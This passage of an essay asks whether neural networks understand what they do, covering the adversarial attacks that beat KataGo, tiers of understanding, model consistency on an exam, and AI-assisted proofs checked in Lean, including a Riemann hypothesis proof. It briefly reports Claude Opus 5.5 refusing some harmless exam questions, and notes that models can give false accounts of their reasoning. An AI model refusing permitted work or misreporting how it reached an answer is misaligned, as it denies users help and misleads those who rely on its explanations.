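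KataGo had apparently learned something that agreed with the capture rule in almost every position that arises when both sides play well. It failed in these attacks, even though the rule for capturing a ring is the same as for any other group. Before them, it was reasonable to think that KataGo had grasped how capturing works, because it had judged the safety of groups better than any person could in millions of games. Searching ten million positions per move reduced the mistakes, but didn't fully make up for the network misjudging so many of them.

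### Three tiers and a committee

Beckmann and Queloz think we should ask what kind of understanding a network has, and in which part of its work, instead of whether it understands at all. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers by what the network connects.

| Tier | What the network connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
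| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, which may change | The Othello network's record of the board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | The circle method for adding modulo 113 |

Their evidence for the bottom tier includes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic held the bridge pattern at ten times its normal maximum. The model then steered every conversation to the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, said that it was the bridge. This makes it hard to argue that the pattern merely accompanies mentions of the bridge.

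Whether the network reaches the top tier is more doubtful. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for understanding, because it replaced thousands of separate facts with one rule and can handle new sums. But a pupil who learns long multiplication by rote also has a general method, and we hesitated to say that he understood multiplication. The network would also have to be retrained to add modulo 100, whereas a pupil who understood remainders would only have to divide by a different number.

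The paper calls understanding crystallised if training has fixed it, and fluid if a system can find a new principle when it meets an unfamiliar problem. The addition network has only the crystallised kind. If understanding includes the ability to adapt when the problem changes, crystallised understanding is only part of it.

In large language models, mechanisms from every tier run alongside memorisation and shallow rules. Beckmann and Queloz compare such a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. In a study they cite, Merullo and others removed weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning was largely unharmed.

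Even when one mechanism in a network works correctly, others can also override it. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, whatever the argument is about. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements were.

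Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't determine from even very broad success whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many shallow rules. This is probably too strong, because some kinds of success are much easier to explain by principles, especially success on problems chosen to defeat the known shortcuts. But they are right that breadth alone isn't enough, since a large enough collection of shallow rules could cover a wide range of problems and fail only on those nobody has tried.

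Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends describing what a system can reliably do, without treating its fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. This is sensible, though its usefulness depends largely on what "reliably" means.

### Small changes and repeated tries

Models in *Humanity's First Exam* differ greatly in the gap between their scores on single tries and on whole families of four variants. In the last column, a family counts only if the model got all sixteen tries right.

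| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times out of four on one question | Right on all sixteen tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than seven percentage points on a single try, but by more than 29 points on whole families of four questions. About four of those points come from Claude Opus 5.5 refusing to answer some harmless questions. Astra's first two scores are almost the same, so it must fail nearly the same few questions every time. If it fails about 2% of questions, and each failure is in a different family, about 8% of families will contain a failure, which is close to the actual figure of 7.6%.

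A model that lacked some ability, such as counting, should tend to fail all four variants in a family of counting questions. Kelly and colleagues found that failing all four was unusual. For the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had only one failed variant. The models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three variants combined. The researchers had checked that all four variants followed the same logic.

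This is what we would expect if models rely on many narrow rules and a small change can trigger the wrong one. In 8% of wrong answers, for instance, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had been changed, or accepted a false assumption in the question. But most of the mistakes were in reading pictures, and a model that reasoned soundly could still miss something hidden by overlapping objects. We therefore can't tell from these scores alone whether a model applied the wrong rule or misread the picture.

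People also use patchworks of rules and fail on odd cases. Fielders can catch a ball without predicting where it will land, and students in Lille improved a wheel without understanding it much better. If such failures rule out understanding in networks, they seem to rule it out in people too. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on shortcuts, but answer that people can notice when a shortcut is failing, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases.

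The Go attacks support this answer. An amateur can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation and then apply it to rings of any shape, whereas KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to a slightly different ring. How a system recovers from a failure may therefore be better evidence of its understanding than the failure itself. But unlike KataGo, current language models can read an explanation, and they can override some of their shortcuts by reasoning for longer. Longer reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon greatly with mathematics and rule-following, but raised its score on pictures only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

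The exam can't show whether people are more consistent than models, because each person had only one try at one question from a family. People averaged 90.8%. If every try had that chance of success, independently of the others, a person would get sixteen in a row right about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because their mistakes, like the models', are likely to be concentrated on certain questions.

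People and models also find different things hard. In the larger set of questions from which the researchers chose the exam, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematics and rule-following. The models did the opposite on the exam itself. The researchers kept only questions on which a model's failure would look absurd, and they could have built an equally embarrassing exam for people. Three of the four people they asked to list the capital letters in a sentence missed a letter or added one.

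## Mathematical proofs that nobody understands

Since 1976, mathematicians have had proofs that a computer can check but no person can take in. Unlike an exam score, a proof shows how the answer was reached, because it sets out every step from the assumptions to the conclusion. We might therefore expect anyone who has a proof to know why the result is true, but someone who can't take in the steps may not.

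### Four colours

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie asked whether this was true in 1852, while colouring a map of the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kempe's plan remained useful despite the mistake. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. If one of its countries had only three neighbours, we could shrink that country to a point, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back in a colour its neighbours don't use. So this map has no such country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if this kind of argument rules it out.

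A country whose four neighbours are, in order, red, blue, green and yellow needs a further trick. If no chain of red and green countries links the red neighbour to the green one, swapping the two colours in every red-green chain that starts at the red neighbour frees red for the country in the middle. If a chain does link them, it cuts off the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in every blue-yellow chain that starts at the blue neighbour frees blue.

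It is enough to consider maps where three countries meet at every corner, counting the sea as a country. Each country gets the number 6 − *n*, where *n* is how many neighbours it has. These numbers always add up to 12. On a cube, for instance, each of the six faces has four neighbours and gets the number 2, which makes 12 in total. At least one country must therefore have a positive number, which means it has five neighbours or fewer. Only the case of five neighbours remained. Kempe tried to settle it with two swaps, but Heawood showed that one can spoil the other.

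Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced this case with a list of nearly 2,000 larger clusters of countries. They showed by hand that every map must contain one of these clusters, by moving the numbers between neighbouring countries according to fixed rules. A map without any of the clusters would end up with no positive numbers, which is impossible because the total is still 12.

A computer then showed that each cluster is reducible. A ring of 14 countries around a cluster has 199,291 essentially different colourings. In the simplest version of the check, the program had to show that each colouring either extends to the countries inside or can be turned, by swapping colours, into one that does. The whole job took more than a thousand hours. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a significant error in the part done by hand, and Appel and Haken corrected it.

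### Whether a proof has to be readable

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four colour theorem meant changing the idea of a proof. A person can go through a traditional proof from beginning to end, but nobody can do that with the computer's part of this one. People believe it because of a computer's output, which is more like the result of an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they write "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. He granted that we have better grounds for trusting computers, but thought that relying on their output in a proof had the same form.

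Paul Teller replied in 1980 that going through a proof is how people check that it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Adding a thousand numbers by machine isn't a new kind of arithmetic. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long calculations by hand also rely on trust that nobody made a mistake. The error in Kempe's proof, which went unnoticed for eleven years, and the error Schmidt found both support them, since both were in parts that people had checked.

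Much of the worry about trust has since gone. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of the theorem in Coq, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The proof covered both what Appel and Haken had done by hand and what they had left to the computer. It used a shorter list of 633 clusters that Neil Robertson and three colleagues had published in 1997.

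In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston asked what mathematicians accomplish. He thought it better to ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, as Sanderson (2026) recalls in *If math is more than proof*. Thurston wrote that few people had really doubted Appel and Haken's result, and that the unease about it came from a desire to understand it as well as know that it was true.

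Thurston had seen something similar in his own career. In the 1970s he proved theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, so fast that other people left the subject. His proofs were correct and he understood them, but other mathematicians had not learned his way of thinking. When he moved on to three-dimensional geometry, he put more effort into teaching people how he thought, and that field grew. This is only his account of why people came and went, but it shows that the person who wrote a proof can understand it well without that understanding spreading to others.

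### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Many mathematicians had considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in their subject. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and came without a readable paper.

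The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function:

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

The same function is also a product with one factor for each prime number, so it contains information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and look for its zeros, the values of *s* where the function equals 0. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the usual estimate is 38,263 too high. The hypothesis limits the error at that size to about 1.1 million, and gives a similar limit for every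 larger size. Alpöge also proved the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions.

The proof is correct. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

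People can explain far less of it. Alpöge outlined the argument in a short note, but Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that it made no sense to experts. One wrote that only the Lean code gave any reason to take it seriously. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and gave the length as 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

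Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of several AI models, and a draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which bounds a weighted sum over powers of primes from above. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in the ordinary language of number theory, but doesn't fully prove any of them. So a reader can follow the last stage of the argument, but has to rely on Lean for most of the rest.

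### What a checker needs

A program can check a proof without understanding it. Suppose a proof has established *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". The checker compares the first *A* with the second, symbol by symbol, and if they match, it allows *B*. It would do the same whatever *A* and *B* meant, much like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Lean's rules are more complicated but just as mechanical. Not understanding a proof can even be an advantage, because a reader who has grasped the main idea may miss a gap, as Kempe's readers did.

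Somebody does have to understand the statement being proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, and only someone who knows what Fermat meant will notice the problem.

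This was easy to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library. It is harder to rule out for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean in October 2026. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code that same month, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so.

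### Whether the finder understood

It is harder to say whether Claude understands the proof it helped to find. It can't have looked the proof up, since nobody had one, or found it by blind search. Even a proof with only 100 steps and ten options at each would have 10<sup>100</sup> sequences to try, so something must have picked out the promising steps. But as with the chess networks that found a winning move and then discarded it, a feel for promising steps may fall well short of grasping how the whole argument fits together.

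Some of that guidance came from Alpöge. Quanta Magazine reports that the result seems to have required his expertise, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Unlike Clever Hans's questioners, he didn't know the answer, so he couldn't give it away. Still, the achievement was joint, and we can't tell from it how much Claude understood alone. Alpöge also said he had made the proof long on purpose and expected most of it to be unnecessary, so its enormous length doesn't show that Claude lacked a sense of what mattered.

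Someone who understood a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could say where it breaks down for a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied in 1936. The function is a sum of multiples of two Dirichlet *L*-functions. It has the same kind of mirror symmetry as the zeta function, but it can't be written as a product over the primes, and some of its zeros are off the critical line. Any correct proof must therefore fail for it at some step. If Claude could find that step and say what would still hold without it, it would be explaining the proof and adapting it to a changed problem. Models can give false accounts of how they reached an answer, but mathematicians could check this explanation against the proof itself.

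### The medallists and their critics

Mathematicians were arguing about AI proofs before November. In September, OpenAI had released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most famous open questions. The best-known protest came a week after such a breakthrough, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. In that protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that the companies' race to do so harms the subject.

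The medallists describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists say that AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. They fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts could "destroy fertile ground", though they also think that AI could speed up genuine understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

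Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of this, but not with the ranking of aims. Some mathematicians work on problems mainly to gain understanding, while others seek understanding mainly to solve problems. Gowers thinks the subject has benefited from having both, and doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers that their temperament is wrong. This is a fair objection to the declaration's wording, but a weaker one to its practical concern, because even mathematicians who care only about solutions have relied on other people's ideas to find them.

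Two other replies appeared together in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have rewarded output for decades. It would be strange, he writes, to build such institutions and then blame machines for being efficient. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, just as people use satellite navigation without knowing how it works.

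Nguyen is right that knowing a theorem is true can be useful even when nobody knows why. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that never errs if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. For a 20-digit number, a later result by Eric Bach reduces the test to about 4,200 quick calculations. Alpöge's proof removes that condition, and would do so even if nobody ever read it. But satellite navigation is a poor comparison for mathematics as a whole. Its users don't need to understand it because its engineers do, and those engineers can repair it or build something better. Mathematicians can't yet reuse the idea behind a theorem on other problems if nobody knows why the theorem is true.

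In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and conclude that the AI results don't qualify. Their argument is a stronger version of Tymoczko's, and Teller's reply still applies. Miller's test is now known for certain to work, and it is hard to see how anything but a proof could have established that.

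### Explaining the work on video

Authors used to be able to explain their own proofs because they had found them. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, says that credit and responsibility should stay with people. One of its coauthors, David Holmes, told Quanta Magazine that authorship had combined several roles, including having the idea and being able to answer questions about it. Hexagon, a new preprint server, asks contributors how much of a paper they understand.

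STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper for its 2027 meeting to have a video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions at the conference, where researchers go to learn from one another. The organisers also worried about the number of submissions, which they expected to rise from about 800 at each of the two previous meetings to between 1,200 and 1,600. STOC's public list shows 1,665, even with a limit of five per author.

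STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute video on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the hardest steps. An author must appear on screen and give the talk personally, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The rule will probably catch authors who have barely read their own papers. It is less likely to catch someone who rehearses an explanation that an AI wrote, because viewers of a recording can't ask about a slightly different case. The organisers call the rules an experiment. A few minutes of live questions would be a better test, though it would be harder to run for 1,665 papers.

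### Recovering the understanding afterwards

Once a correct proof exists, people can study it, and sometimes they make quick progress. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. One version concerns long lists of equations such as *x* − *y* = 3, in which only remainders after division by a fixed number count. According to the conjecture, if that number is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell lists where 99% of the equations can hold at once from lists where at most 1% can. Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with Khot, several other experts and GPT-6 Astra. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson reports that she gave two whiteboard talks on it within a month of the release, and he thinks she probably understands it as well as anyone.

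Work on the four-colour theorem went more slowly. Robertson and his colleagues cut the list of clusters by about two thirds and simplified the part done by hand. Gonthier found that writing a formal proof forced him to be clear about why each part works. Mathematicians understand the strategy completely, and a student can learn it in an afternoon. Nearly thirty years of effort produced a shorter and more reliable proof, but it does not explain why all 633 clusters turn out to be reducible.

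Some mathematical results may have no underlying reason to find. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to study whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 and impossible for those up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility took up about 200 terabytes. It doesn't explain why the limit falls at 7,825, which looks like an accident and may be one.

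The Riemann proof looks more promising than that, because it isn't just a long list of cases. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Quanta Magazine, cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), so experts already know many of its ingredients. A shortened version appeared five days after the original, and Jack Thorne has since given a talk on the proof in Cambridge, where the audience nearly overfilled the lecture theatre (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Aaronson still expects that it will take years to distil the ideas.

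Somebody has to want to do that work. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Sanderson proposes rewarding "motivated explanations", which explain how anyone would think of an idea, but admits that no program will ever be able to check them as Lean checks proofs. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute, which offered the prize for the Riemann hypothesis in 2000, won't pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.
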